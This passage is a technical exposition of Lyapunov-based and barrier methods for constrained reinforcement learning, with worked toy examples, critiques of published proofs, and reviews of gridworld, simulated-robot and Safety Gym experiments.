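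If L is exactly the baseline's expected remaining cost, a new policy is not allowed to raise expected cost at any state. To permit riskier policies, Chow and colleagues add an auxiliary cost ε(s) ≥ 0 at each state and let L(s) be the baseline's expected remaining cost, real plus auxiliary. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021) describes L in the same way.

The condition on a new policy π then becomes

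Σ_a [π(a|s) − π_B(a|s)] [ c(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) L(s′) ] ≤ ε(s)

The left side is the extra cost, measured by L, that π adds at s compared with the baseline. The auxiliary cost is therefore the slack available at each state for changing the policy. The total slack is limited because L(s_0), which equals J_C(π_B) plus the expected sum of auxiliary costs over an episode, must not exceed d.

The simplest choice is to give every state the same auxiliary cost:

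ε = (d − J_C(π_B)) / (expected episode length under π_B)

This divides the baseline's margin equally among the steps of an average episode and makes L(s_0) equal to d. If the expected length is hard to calculate, the maximum length can replace it, which gives a smaller ε and a stricter constraint.

Suppose the short-path agent starts from the baseline "always take the long path", with q = 0 and J_C = 0. Its episodes have two steps, so ε = 0.2/2 = 0.1. The allowance is 0.1 on the long path, 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 at the hazard, and 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 at the start. The condition at the start is

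1.1q + 0.1(1 − q) ≤ 0.2

so q can be at most 0.1. The agent has no choice to make on either path, so the slack there goes unused.

So far, this is no better than dividing the limit equally among the time steps. But the agent can now adopt q = 0.1 as its baseline and build a new Lyapunov function. The margin is 0.1, so ε is 0.05 and the condition allows q = 0.15. With q = 0.15 as the next baseline, the margin is 0.05 and the condition allows q = 0.175. Each rebuild halves the margin, and q approaches 0.2 without exceeding it.

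In the two-gate example, the condition avoids CPO's error. The baseline again passes each gate with probability 0.4, which leaves a margin of 0.04. If each gate counts as one step, the expected length is 1.4 and ε is 0.04/1.4, or about 0.029. At the second gate, the allowance and the maximum passing probability are both 0.429. The first gate's probability times 0.429 must be at most 0.2, so that probability can be up to 0.467. At both maximums, the true expected cost is 0.467 × 0.429 = 0.2, exactly the limit. Unlike CPO's estimate, the condition accounts for the additional visits to the second gate, because the constraint at the first gate includes the second gate's allowance.

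### Where to put the slack

An equal auxiliary cost is only one way to divide the margin, and how the margin is divided can matter as much as its size. The table shows the first update from q = 0 for four choices of auxiliary cost.

| Auxiliary cost | L at the start | L at the hazard | L on the long path | Largest q allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 at every state | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 at the start only | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
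| 0.2 on the long path only | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| any amount x at the hazard only | 0 | 1 + x | 0 | 0 |

Putting all the slack at the start, where the agent chooses its path, allows the best feasible policy at once. Slack at the hazard allows no change to the policy, because the baseline never goes there. The extra allowance therefore does not reach the start, and it raises the computed cost of the short path.

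Chow and colleagues prove that a good division always exists. For some auxiliary cost, which may be negative at some states, L equals the optimal policy's expected remaining cost, so the optimal policy meets the condition. At each state, this auxiliary cost is the increase in expected cost from choosing the action there with the optimal policy instead of the baseline. (The formula in their appendix has the opposite sign, but they use only its size.) In the example, the auxiliary cost is 0.2 at the start and zero elsewhere. Calculating it requires the optimal policy, which the agent is still trying to find.

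As a substitute, they propose the largest auxiliary cost that the limit permits, which they find with a linear program:

maximise Σ_s ε(s)  subject to  Σ_s N(s) ε(s) ≤ d − J_C(π_B)  and  ε(s) ≥ 0

where N(s) is the expected number of visits to s in one episode under the baseline. Each unit of auxiliary cost at s uses up N(s) of the margin, so it is cheapest at the state with the fewest visits. The solution puts everything there.

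For the short-path agent, that state is the hazard. At q = 0 the agent never visits it, so the program has no finite solution. At q = 0.1 the margin is 0.1 and the agent visits the hazard 0.1 times per episode, so the hazard's auxiliary cost is 1. The allowance is then 2 at the hazard, 0 on the long path and 0.2 at the start. The condition is 2q ≤ 0.2, so q cannot rise above its current value of 0.1. From any other feasible q above zero, the condition likewise prevents any increase, so an agent that followed the linear program would never improve.

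Chow and colleagues justify the program by saying that a larger auxiliary cost gives a larger set of policies. This is true of the auxiliary cost at the state where the policy changes, but a larger auxiliary cost at later states can shrink the set.

The constant form is safer, though it has a milder version of the same problem. It adds ε to L for every remaining step, so longer routes appear to have a higher cost even if they have no real cost. If the long path took ten steps instead of one, ε would be 0.2/11 and the first update would allow only q = 0.022. In the published reviews of Chow and colleagues' paper, a referee asked whether the auxiliary cost has to be constant. Feasibility does not require it, but these examples suggest that progress depends heavily on the choice.

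### Safe policy iteration and safe value iteration

The Lyapunov condition is linear in the action probabilities at each state, so it fits easily into dynamic programming. Chow and colleagues adapt two classical algorithms. Safe policy iteration works as follows:

1. Start with a feasible policy, such as one that minimises expected cost, and use it as the baseline.
2. Calculate the baseline's expected remaining cost from each state, choose the auxiliary cost, and build L.
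3. Calculate the baseline's expected remaining reward from each state.
4. At each state, choose the action probabilities that maximise immediate reward plus expected remaining reward, subject to the Lyapunov condition.
5. Make the resulting policy the new baseline and return to step 2.

Step 4 solves a small linear program at each state, with one variable per action, and the solution may mix actions.

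Safe value iteration does not fully evaluate each policy's reward. Instead, it keeps a running estimate of the value of each action:

1. Start with any value estimate and a Lyapunov function for a feasible baseline, with an auxiliary cost of zero.
2. At each state, find the action probabilities that maximise the current estimate, subject to the Lyapunov condition. These form the next policy.
3. Update the estimate for each action to its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state under that policy.
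4. Build a new Lyapunov function from the policy and return to step 2.

When later rounds use the constant form, the short-path agent's first policy is still q = 0, because the auxiliary cost starts at zero. The policy then moves to q = 0.1, 0.15 and so on, as in policy iteration.

These algorithms use a value for every state and action, and *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) notes that applying them to continuous actions is not straightforward. Versions for larger problems approximate these values with neural networks.

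### What the proofs guarantee

In both algorithms, a feasible baseline leads to another feasible baseline. If the current baseline is feasible, its margin is at least zero, so a suitable L exists. The baseline meets the condition, so step 4 of policy iteration always has a solution. By the proof above, that solution is feasible and can serve as the next baseline.

Policy iteration also never lowers the expected reward. Keeping the baseline's action probabilities is always permitted, so the new choice at each state is at least as good as the baseline's if the baseline is followed afterwards. Repeating this argument step by step shows that the new policy's expected reward is at least as high as the baseline's from every state. Since the expected rewards never fall from one iteration to the next and have an upper bound, they converge. To make the policies converge too, Chow and colleagues add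 small regularisation terms that break ties between equally good solutions.

Value iteration does not guarantee the same steady improvement, because its estimates may not match the reward of the policy it is using. Chow and colleagues claim that it converges, but their proof shows only that the initial value estimate eventually stops mattering.

None of this shows that either algorithm finds the best feasible policy. For that, Chow and colleagues need the baseline to be close to an optimal policy. They measure the distance at each state by total variation, which is the share of probability that one policy would have to move between actions to match the other. At every state, this distance must be at most

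(d − J_C(π_B)) / (2 T² c_max)

where T is the maximum episode length and c_max is the largest possible cost of a single step. A second bound also has to hold. Under these conditions, they construct a Lyapunov function that permits an optimal policy, and standard dynamic programming can then find it. They describe this as the first result to connect optimality in CMDPs to Bellman's principle of optimality, on which dynamic programming rests.

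A referee objected that nobody can check this assumption computationally, because it refers to the unknown optimum. A more serious problem is that, in the short-path example, the assumption fails for every baseline except the optimum. With T = 2 and c_max = 1, the distance must be at most an eighth of the margin, but the distance from any feasible q to the optimal 0.2 equals the margin.

This happens whenever the optimal policy's expected cost equals the limit. Moving a share x of the action probability at every state can raise the expected cost by at most x·T²·c_max, because each of up to T choices affects at most T·c_max of later cost. An optimal policy that satisfies the assumption can therefore use at most half of the baseline's margin, so its cost is strictly below the limit unless the margin is zero. Such a policy would also be optimal without the limit, because if an infeasible policy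 had a higher return, mixing in a little of it would raise the return while keeping the cost under d.

So the theorem covers only problems in which the limit does not affect the best achievable return, or in which the baseline is already optimal. Chow and colleagues use it to justify rebuilding L from each new policy, arguing that the condition will permit an optimal policy once the baseline is close enough to one. This argument fails in problems where the limit affects the best achievable return. The short-path agent still approaches the optimum, but for reasons specific to that example.

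Chow and colleagues also assume that episodes have a fixed maximum length under every policy whose choices depend only on the current state. In the published version, they admit that this "may seem restrictive". A referee pointed out that it prevents the agent from ever visiting the same state twice, since an agent that can return once can return any number of times. The grid experiments do not appear to satisfy the assumption. The optimality theorem needs it, but the proof of feasibility does not, because that proof works for episodes of any length as long as L is finite.

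### Stalling when no slack remains

Near the limit, a log barrier becomes steep, while a Lyapunov method leaves the agent less freedom to change its policy. As the baseline's margin shrinks, so does the auxiliary cost at every state the baseline visits. At a margin of zero, the agent may adopt only policies that add no expected cost at any of these states, even if an equal reduction elsewhere would offset the increase.

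This does not reduce the short-path agent's reward, because the agent makes only one choice and reaches zero margin only at the optimum. Suppose each episode has two such choices in sequence. The first short path earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 3. Each has a cost of 1, and the limit on the total is still 0.2. The best policy never takes the first short path and takes the second with probability 0.2, for an expected reward of 0.6.

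If the baseline always takes the long paths, an episode now has four steps, so the constant auxiliary cost is 0.2/4 = 0.05. The probabilities of taking the two short paths both rise to 0.05, then to 0.075, and so on towards 0.1, where the agent has used up the cost limit and its expected reward is only 0.4. To improve, it would have to take the first short path less often and the second more often. The algorithm does not make the first change because it reduces reward, and the condition does not permit the second because it adds cost. Because each state's change is evaluated separately, the agent remains at two thirds of the best reward.

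A Lagrangian method applies the same multiplier to cost in both choices. With a multiplier of 3, the first short path adds clearly less reward than three times its added cost, while for the second the two are equal. The Lagrangian method could therefore find the better division of the margin, though its policies may break the limit during training. The Lyapunov method loses reward because it divides the margin before it is known where that margin will earn the most.

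Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, also criticise the need for a baseline near the optimum, which is especially unrealistic when training starts from a random policy. At each state, their method adds the expected cost incurred so far to the expected cost still to come, subtracts the current cost so that it isn't counted twice, and requires the result to be at most d. It does not share out the margin in advance.

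This guarantees feasibility only if successive policies are close. The bound on the distance between them is the margin divided by 2T²c_max, the same expression as in Chow and colleagues' assumption, but now it limits each update. In their grid-world task, with a cost limit of 20, a cost of 10 per pit and up to 200 steps, the bound would permit even a zero-cost policy to move at most 0.0025% of the action probability at any state. The permitted change shrinks to zero as the margin does.

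The constraint can also be stricter than the Lyapunov condition. In the short-path example, any episode that reaches the hazard has a total cost of 1, so the constraint fails at the hazard and rules out the short path. A Lyapunov function can give the hazard an allowance of 1.1 because the agent rarely goes there. Satija and colleagues acknowledge that their final policy may be suboptimal and leave open by how much. In their grid-world experiment, which used learned value functions, their method kept costs within the limit better than the Lyapunov method but earned less reward.

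### Planning on a grid

Chow and colleagues first tested their algorithms on a planning problem with known rewards and transition probabilities. An agent crosses a 25 × 25 grid to a randomly placed destination on the far side. Reaching it earns a reward of 1,000, and every move subtracts 1. With probability 0.05, a move goes to a random neighbouring cell instead of the chosen one. Some cells contain obstacles, and each time the agent enters one it incurs a cost of 1. In the standard setting, the expected cost may not exceed 5 and an episode lasts at most 200 steps.

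They varied the obstacle density from 0 to 0.5 and averaged the results over 20 trials. The initial baseline was the policy with the lowest expected cost. Besides the Lagrangian method, they compared two ways of replacing the limit with a stricter constraint, each with both policy and value iteration. One divided the limit equally among time steps, which allowed an expected cost of only 0.025 per step.

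The other, the super-martingale surrogate, calculates an upper bound on cost in which every action counts for at least d. Low-cost outcomes therefore cannot offset high-cost ones. At the start of the short-path example, the short path counts as 1 and the long path as 0.2, so only q = 0 keeps the average within the limit.

| Method | Cost limit | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Safe policy iteration | met at every density | good at every density |
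| Safe value iteration | met at every density | near-optimal at low densities, worse as density rose |
| Equal division and super-martingale surrogate | met | close to that of the initial baseline |
| Lagrangian | exceeded as density rose | near-optimal in most settings |

Chow and colleagues attribute the decline of safe value iteration at higher densities to numerical instability, and the Lagrangian method's violations to numerical problems. The results support their claim that a Lyapunov constraint is much less conservative than the two stricter substitutes. Stalling did not prevent policy iteration from finding good policies on these grids, though a grid with many alternative routes and a generous limit may be an easy test.

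With a known model, solving a single linear program over occupancy measures also gives the exact optimum. Chow and colleagues included this method as a reference and compared running times on a larger, 60 × 60 grid. The linear program took over 9,500 seconds. Each iteration of the safe algorithms took about 25 seconds. Policy iteration needed 60 iterations, or roughly 1,500 seconds in total, and value iteration needed about 200, or roughly 5,000 seconds. One referee still considered these times very long for a grid world.

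The Lyapunov approach saves time, but the main reason to prefer it is that Chow and colleagues could extend it to unknown environments. They thought it was unclear how to do this for the exact program. The planning experiment does not test that extension, because it used the true transition probabilities to compute every L. Its feasible policies confirm the proof but don't show what happens when the agent has to estimate L from its own episodes.

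## Lyapunov constraints with learned value functions

An agent in an unknown environment cannot calculate a Lyapunov function exactly, because it has only the transitions it has experienced. If there are too many states to list, it also needs neural networks to generalise to states it has not visited. A network that estimates future reward or cost is called a *critic*. The Lyapunov condition stays the same, but every quantity in it becomes an estimate, so a policy can satisfy the estimated condition while its true expected cost is over the limit.

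### Safe DQN and safe policy improvement

Chow and colleagues turned their two planning algorithms into learning algorithms, deriving safe DQN from value iteration and safe policy improvement from policy iteration. Like DQN, a standard algorithm for learning action values, both store past transitions in a *replay buffer* and train on random batches from it. They are therefore *off-policy*, meaning that they evaluate the current policy partly with data that earlier policies collected.

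Each algorithm trains three critics, which estimate what follows if the agent takes action a in state s:

- Q_R(s, a), the reward still to come
- Q_C(s, a), the cost still to come
- Q_T(s, a), the number of steps still to come.

The third critic is there because the constant auxiliary cost ε is the baseline's margin divided by its expected episode length. If Q(s_0) is a critic's average over the baseline's actions at the starting state, then

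ε = (d − Q_C(s_0)) / Q_T(s_0)  and  Q_L(s, a) = Q_C(s, a) + ε Q_T(s, a)

Q_L is the Lyapunov function for a state and action. With separate networks for cost and stopping time, the algorithm can recombine them whenever ε changes, without retraining either one. One iteration then goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy for an episode and add the transitions to the buffer.
2. Draw a batch from the buffer, update the three critics, and recalculate ε and Q_L.
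3. At each state in the batch, find the action probabilities π′ that maximise Σ_a π′(a|s) Q_R(s, a), subject to Σ_a [π′(a|s) − π_B(a|s)] Q_L(s, a) ≤ ε.
4. Train a policy network to reproduce these probabilities.

For the short-path agent with the baseline q = 0, accurate critics give a cost of 1 for the short path and 0 for the long path, with two steps for each. So ε is 0.1, Q_L is 1.2 for the short path and 0.2 for the long one, and the constraint allows q = 0.1, as the exact calculation did.

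Step 3 is a small linear program. When there are many actions, Chow and colleagues suggest adding a bonus for randomness, with weight τ. The solution then has the form

π′(a|s) ∝ exp( [Q_R(s, a) − λ(s) Q_L(s, a)] / τ )

and a binary search finds λ(s). Each state therefore has its own Lagrange multiplier, but the algorithm calculates it from the current constraint instead of building it up from past violations.

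Step 4 is *policy distillation*. The agent cannot solve a linear program for every state, so it solves one for each state in the batch and relies on the policy network to generalise. Training minimises the batch average of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

The two algorithms differ in how they train the reward critic, Q_R. Safe DQN trains it as if the agent will follow the linear program's solution at the next state, while safe policy improvement trains it as if the agent will keep following the current policy. Safe policy improvement can also take a partial step, to (1 − α)π_k + απ′ for some α between 0 and 1. Because the Lyapunov condition is linear, this mixture meets it if π_k and π′ both do. A partial step also changes the action probabilities less, which reduces the effect of any error in the critics.

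### The gridworld results

Chow and colleagues tested both algorithms on the 25 × 25 obstacle grid without giving them the transition probabilities. They ran four versions, with a limit of 1 or 5 expected obstacle hits and with the agent observing either its location or an image of the whole map. Each iteration collected one episode of 100 steps and made ten updates on batches of 128 transitions. The baseline changed every 50 iterations. They compared the results with those of the unconstrained versions of both algorithms and a Lagrangian method whose multiplier they chose by an extensive grid search.

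The experiments started from a randomised baseline to make the tasks harder. The theory requires a feasible baseline, so it did not cover the early part of these runs. Both safe algorithms still learned policies that met the limit and earned good returns, in some cases close to those of the unconstrained algorithms. Once either safe algorithm had found a safe policy, all its later policies were also safe. The Lagrangian method often earned less and was more likely to break the limit during training. When the agent observed only its location, the Lagrangian method did not stay safe throughout training, even with a limit of 5.

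This supports the idea that the Lyapunov constraint preserves feasibility, at least on a small grid and in results averaged over 20 trials. It does not show how soon an agent will find a feasible policy. In *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021) ran safe DQN on similar grids with the same network sizes and training schedule, and it reached a safe policy only at the end of training.

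### How small errors add up

The proof that a Lyapunov method keeps policies feasible applies the condition once per step, so an error in the condition also counts once per step. Suppose that errors in the critics let a new policy π exceed the true condition by up to e at every state. Its first step then gives

L(s_0) + e ≥ E[ c_0 + L(s_1) ]

and each further step adds another e to the left side. Over a whole episode,

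J_C(π) ≤ L(s_0) + e × (expected number of steps) ≤ d + e × (expected number of steps)

With discounting, the expected number of steps becomes 1/(1 − γ). For an episode of 100 steps and e = 0.05, the bound allows the expected cost to exceed its limit by 5. The expected cost could then reach twice the gridworld's limit of 5, or six times the limit of 1.

The slack ε can be much smaller than such an error. With a margin of 1 and episodes of 100 steps, ε is only 0.01, so an error of e = 0.05 is five times the change the constraint is supposed to control. The agent could restore the guarantee by subtracting e from ε, but here that would give −0.04, so it could make only changes that appeared to reduce cost by at least 0.04.

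A critic error that is the same for every action in a state cancels out, because the constraint compares actions within a state. If the agent keeps the baseline's action probabilities, the difference is zero, however poor the critic. The dangerous errors concern actions that the baseline seldom takes, for which the agent has the least data. For example, at q = 0 the short-path agent never encounters the hazard. If its critic estimates the cost of the short path as 0.4 instead of 1, the constraint allows q = 0.25, which is over the limit. Such errors do not average out, because the linear program favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

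Old data can have the same effect. Suppose the two-gate agent has just adopted passing probabilities of 0.467 and 0.429, which bring its expected cost to the limit of 0.2. Its buffer is still full of episodes from the previous baseline, so its critic still estimates the cost at the second gate as 0.4. The estimated total is 0.467 × 0.4, or 0.187, which is below the limit even though the true expected cost is not. The next update therefore raises the probabilities to 0.489 and 0.438, and the true expected cost rises to 0.214.

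Distillation adds another error, since the policy network only approximates the solutions of the linear programs. Its loss penalizes a probability that is slightly too high about as much as one that is slightly too low, although only one of these errors raises cost. The network must also generalize to states outside the batch, where no constraint was checked.

### Continuous actions: projecting the parameters

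A speed or a motor torque can take any value in a range, so a linear program can no longer have one variable per action. Chow, Nachum and three colleagues extended the method to continuous actions in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*. They combined it with PPO and with DDPG, an off-policy algorithm that trains a policy to output a single action for each state by following the critic's gradient.

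Their theory discounts future costs over episodes that never end, so the discounted number of remaining steps is 1/(1 − γ) whatever the agent does. The auxiliary cost is therefore ε = (1 − γ)(d − J_C(π_B)), which adds the same amount to Q_L for every action. Since this amount doesn't affect how actions compare, the method needs only the cost critic Q_C, not the stopping-time network.

*Parameter projection* looks for new policy parameters θ near the baseline's parameters θ_B that maximise

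(θ − θ_B)ᵀ g_R − (β/2) (θ − θ_B)ᵀ H (θ − θ_B)

subject to (θ − θ_B)ᵀ g_C(s) ≤ ε at every state s. Here g_R is the estimated reward gradient, g_C(s) is the gradient of the expected Q_C at s, H is the matrix for the KL divergence, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. The reward and the constraints are linear approximations, accurate only for small changes in θ.

With infinitely many states, there are infinitely many constraints. The agent could enforce the one at the worst state, but the researchers expected this to make training unstable. They average over sampled states s_1 to s_M instead:

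(θ − θ_B)ᵀ (1/M) Σ_i g_C(s_i) ≤ ε

Dividing both sides by 1 − γ turns this into a limit on the estimated expected cost of the whole policy. The researchers point out that this limit is equivalent to CPO's constraint, so parameter projection is the same as CPO without the line search.

Averaging makes the method practical but removes the main advantage of a Lyapunov constraint. Slack at one state can now offset an excess at another, which is valid only if the agent keeps visiting both states as often as before. In the two-gate example, the averaged constraint would bring back CPO's overshoot, which a separate constraint at each gate avoids.

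### Continuous actions: a safety layer

*Action projection* corrects each action after the policy network has proposed it. The researchers adapted the idea from a 2018 method by Gal Dalal and colleagues for limits on single steps. Let g be the gradient of Q_C with respect to the action, taken at the baseline's action a_B. If the network proposes a_θ, a final *safety layer* outputs the closest action a that satisfies

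(a − a_B)ᵀ g ≤ ε

With one constraint, the solution is

a = a_θ − λg,  where  λ = max( 0, [gᵀ(a_θ − a_B) − ε] / gᵀg )

(The paper's formula adds λg, which would move the action further over the limit.) Suppose a robot's baseline speed is 1, the network outputs 1.5, each extra unit of speed adds 0.4 to the expected cost, and ε is 0.1. The network's speed would add 0.2 to the cost, which exceeds ε by 0.1, so λ is 0.1/0.4² = 0.625. The layer therefore reduces the speed to 1.25, which adds 0.1.

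The layer is part of the policy network, so an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm can train the network with the correction in place. The formula still works with several constraints if at most one binds at a time. Otherwise, the layer has to contain a small optimisation solver. For a Gaussian policy, the layer has to adjust both the mean and the standard deviation.

Unlike the averaged constraint, the layer acts at every state the agent visits, including states it has never sampled. But it depends on the critic and on a linear approximation. If an extra speed of x actually adds 0.4x + 0.8x² to the expected cost, the corrected speed adds 0.15 instead of the 0.1 predicted by the linear approximation.

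The approximation is worst when the baseline already minimises cost, the kind of starting policy that Chow and colleagues suggested in 2018. If the lowest-cost action lies inside the permitted range, the gradient there is zero and the linear constraint allows every action. With a true extra cost of 0.8x², the layer would pass the proposed speed of 1.5 unchanged, although that speed adds 0.2 to the cost, twice the slack. The gradient becomes informative only after the policy has moved away from the lowest-cost action.

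The safety layer needs the baseline's action, but the baseline has its own safety layer, which needs the action of the baseline before it, and so on. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* points out that memory use therefore grows with every iteration. Distilling each corrected policy into a plain network stops this growth, but the paper attributes frequent constraint violations to the resulting copying errors.

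Approximation errors could make a policy infeasible, so the researchers added a recovery update like CPO's and suggested replacing d with (1 − δ)d to leave a buffer.

### Simulated robots and a real one

They tested both projections on four simulated tasks, with ten random seeds for each method.

| Task | Steps per episode | What counts as cost | Limit with DDPG | Limit with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
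| HalfCheetah-Safe | 200 | each step at a speed above 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Point-Circle | 65 | each step outside a safe region | 7 | 7 |
| Point-Gather | 15 | each bomb collected | 4 | 2 |
| Ant-Gather | up to 500 | each bomb collected | 10 | 5 |

The Lyapunov methods quickly brought the average cost under the limit and held it there, while the Lagrangian method's cost fluctuated above and below the limit. On Point-Circle with DDPG, the Lagrangian method earned much more reward but exceeded the limit more often. With PPO on the same task, the Lagrangian method did about as well as the Lyapunov methods.

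Action projection often learned faster than parameter projection and had fewer violations. Among the base algorithms, DDPG, which reuses data from its replay buffer, usually learned faster, but PPO controlled cost better and could meet lower limits. The researchers attribute DDPG's weaker cost control to the mismatch between the states in the buffer and those the current policy visits.

They tuned every method by grid search, including whether to use the recovery update, and reported results for the settings with the best combination of reward and constraint satisfaction. The curves therefore show how each method performs after tuning, and exclude violations during the search itself.

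In a harder experiment, a simulated wheeled robot had to reach goals 5 to 10 metres away in a 22 × 18 metre building, using noisy distance sensors and no map. The cost measured the robot's speed during collisions, so it could touch a wall but not ram it. A trial succeeded if the robot reached the goal before its total cost reached the limit of 100. The Lyapunov methods had higher success rates than the Lagrangian method, and they kept an advantage in a 60 × 47 metre building with goals up to 15 metres away.

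Every method, including the Lyapunov ones, finished training with an expected cost over the limit. The researchers attribute this to approximation error, randomness in the task and an overly strict limit. If the limit was unattainable, the experiment cannot show whether the methods would have kept a feasible policy feasible. It does show that adding a Lyapunov constraint to an algorithm does not guarantee a feasible final policy, let alone feasible policies throughout training.

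A real Fetch robot running a policy trained with action projection travelled 500 metres in an office over five repetitions of 12 tasks, and avoided both furniture and people. It wobbled more than in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped, and sometimes stopped when it could not find a clear path. The test was successful, but the policy had already finished training.

### Estimating the risk of an action

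One response to unreliable critics is to measure how unreliable they are. Jeddi and colleagues keep safe DQN's critics, linear program and distillation, and add a group of networks that predict whether a sequence of actions will violate the constraint. Each network trains on a different resampling of the data, and random parts of it switch off whenever it makes a prediction. The predictions should agree in familiar situations and differ in unfamiliar ones. The agent chooses the actions with the lowest value of

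λ_e × (average predicted probability of violation) + λ_v × (standard deviation of the predictions)

Jeddi and colleagues report λ_v = −2000, which rewards uncertainty, whereas a positive value would penalise it. They say they wanted a small weight to avoid discouraging exploration, but their description of the rule as "risk-averse" does not fit this value.

They rely on safe DQN to keep the agent safe while it explores. In their pseudo-code, however, the agent executes the actions chosen by this rule, while the Lyapunov constraint applies to the distilled policy. So even with perfect critics, the constraint would not guarantee anything about the training episodes.

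The new method still had better results than safe DQN. On grids with fixed obstacles and limits of 1 and 5, the new method met the limit from the early episodes. Another test used a 16 × 16 grid with eight moving obstacles, a limit of 10 hits, and an agent that could see only a 5 × 8 window. The new method again learned a safe policy, while safe DQN became safe only at the end of training.

The new method also differs from safe DQN in using a transformer, a network that gives the agent a memory of earlier observations. This memory alone could explain much of the gain on the second grid, where obstacles move in and out of view.

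### A log barrier on the Lyapunov constraint

*Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, by Harshit Sikchi, Wenxuan Zhou and David Held, joins the two families of methods. Its algorithm, LBPO, starts from a feasible baseline and replaces the projection with a log barrier on the slack at each state. For policies that output a single action π(s), it aims to maximise the average over visited states of

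Q_R(s, π(s)) + η log( ε − [Q_C(s, π(s)) − Q_C(s, π_B(s))] )

The bracketed term is the extra cost of the new action compared with the baseline's. A projection lets the agent use all of ε, so any underestimate of cost can violate the condition. The barrier keeps the agent below ε, which leaves a margin for errors in the cost estimate.

LBPO does not solve this problem exactly. It takes the gradient at the baseline, where the extra cost is zero and the logarithm's argument is ε in every state. The implied multiplier is therefore the same everywhere:

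η/ε = η / [(1 − γ)(d − J_C(π_B))]

This is the multiplier of an ordinary log barrier on the whole policy's margin, with η/(1 − γ) as the barrier parameter. The update direction, averaged over the visited states, also matches that barrier's. So to first order, LBPO is close to IPO with a trust region, and it no longer constrains individual states separately. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.005, the value used in most of the experiments, the multiplier would be 0.05 at a margin of 10, 0.5 at a margin of 1 and 5 at a margin of 0.1.

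The update then goes as far as the trust region allows, with no check that the Lyapunov condition holds at the end of the step. The paper's claimed safety guarantee therefore applies only to the exact problem. In practice, LBPO protects against violations by steering the policy away from the limit early.

The researchers tested it on 12 Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 25, three random seeds and 20 million steps of training. They counted how many of the policies used during training were infeasible. The table gives averages over the eight tasks with the two simpler robots. Returns are percentages of unconstrained PPO's returns.

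| Method | Infeasible policies | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 53% | 47% |
| CPO | 55% | 21% |
| Action projection with DDPG | 49% | 30% |
| Recovery rule only | 68% | 45% |
| LBPO | 6% | 38% |

LBPO's infeasibility rate would be under 2% without PointGoal2, where 34% of its policies were infeasible. The researchers could not find a feasible policy for that task even by training on cost alone. LBPO had no infeasible policies on the four tasks with a four-legged robot, but this means little because no constrained method earned even a tenth of PPO's return on them.

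The "recovery rule only" method maximises reward while the policy is feasible and minimises cost while it is not. The researchers argue that it performs about as well as CPO and action projection, and that recovery after violations therefore explains most of the safety of those methods. In their own results, however, the recovery rule produced more infeasible policies than CPO on nine of the 12 tasks and more than action projection on eight, so the constraints in those methods seem to help, though far less than the theory predicts. The researchers had to write their own version of action projection because the original code was not available.

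"Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization" (LBPO) tests the effect of critic error on a small problem where an agent moves on a plane for ten steps. Reward and cost both equal the agent's distance from its starting point, and the cost limit is 2. The experiment varied the number of samples used to train the cost critic and counted violations over 100 training rounds, averaged over five seeds. With fewer samples, violations rose quickly for CPO and action projection but much less for LBPO. Since more reward always means more cost here, CPO and action projection push the policy right up to the limit, where any underestimate of cost causes a violation, while LBPO keeps some distance. A lower cost limit would give the other methods a similar buffer, so a comparison at equal margins would be needed to show whether the barrier itself reduces the effect of critic error.

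## Where a feasible first policy comes from, and what happens without one

Barrier and Lyapunov methods both rely on induction to keep the policy within its cost limits during training. If the current policy is feasible, then in theory the next one will be too. The induction has to start from a feasible policy, which must be supplied before training begins.

### What the methods need to know

A barrier method with a guarantee needs a starting policy that the user knows has a positive margin under every cost limit. At a margin of zero, the log barrier is minus infinity and LB-SGD's step size is zero. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025) lists this safe start, along with LB-SGD's step-size and sampling rules, as a condition for staying feasible with high probability. A Lyapunov method needs slightly less, since the cost of its baseline policy may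 equal the limit, but there is then no slack to distribute among the states.

Many papers on CMDPs assume only that a strictly feasible policy exists. *CSPO*, for example, assumes that some policy has a margin of at least ξ, without requiring anyone to know which one. This assumption means the limit can be met, but it does not help the agent meet it in the first episode.

No algorithm can guarantee a feasible first policy without prior knowledge. Suppose an agent must choose between two paths, and the cost limit is 0.2. One path has a cost of 1 and the other has no cost, but the agent does not know which is which. Any first policy takes at least one of the paths with probability 0.5 or more. If that path is the hazardous one, the expected cost is at least 0.5, which exceeds the limit. The agent can discover which path is hazardous only by running the policy, so better updates cannot prevent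 this first violation.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion by a different argument in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function*. They write that without prior knowledge, violations are unavoidable because the agent has to visit unsafe states to learn where they are. But a feasible policy can visit unsafe states if it does so rarely enough. For example, if the agent knows that the left path has zero cost and that no episode can cost more than 1, it can take the right path in a fifth of its episodes without exceeding the limit, whatever the right path costs.

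If no episode can cost more than C_max, an agent with margin x below its cost limit can try any unfamiliar behaviour in a share x/C_max of its episodes without exceeding the limit. An agent that starts exactly at the limit has no margin for this exploration.

### Certifying a candidate

A designer usually has a candidate policy whose expected cost is unknown, and has to run it to find out. If the cost of an episode lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of episodes needed to certify a measured margin x with error probability δ:

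n = ln(1/δ) / (2x²)

Showing with 95% confidence that a policy is feasible takes about 150 episodes if the measured margin is 0.1 and about 15,000 if it is 0.01. The agent has to run all of these episodes before anyone knows whether the policy is feasible, and if it is not, running them breaks the limit.

These figures are optimistic. A policy with a true margin of 0.1 has a measured margin below 0.1 about half the time, so a test of 150 episodes would often reject it. With about 600 episodes, the policy would pass at least 95% of the time. Testing several candidates also raises the risk of accepting an infeasible one. If ten infeasible policies each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 40%.

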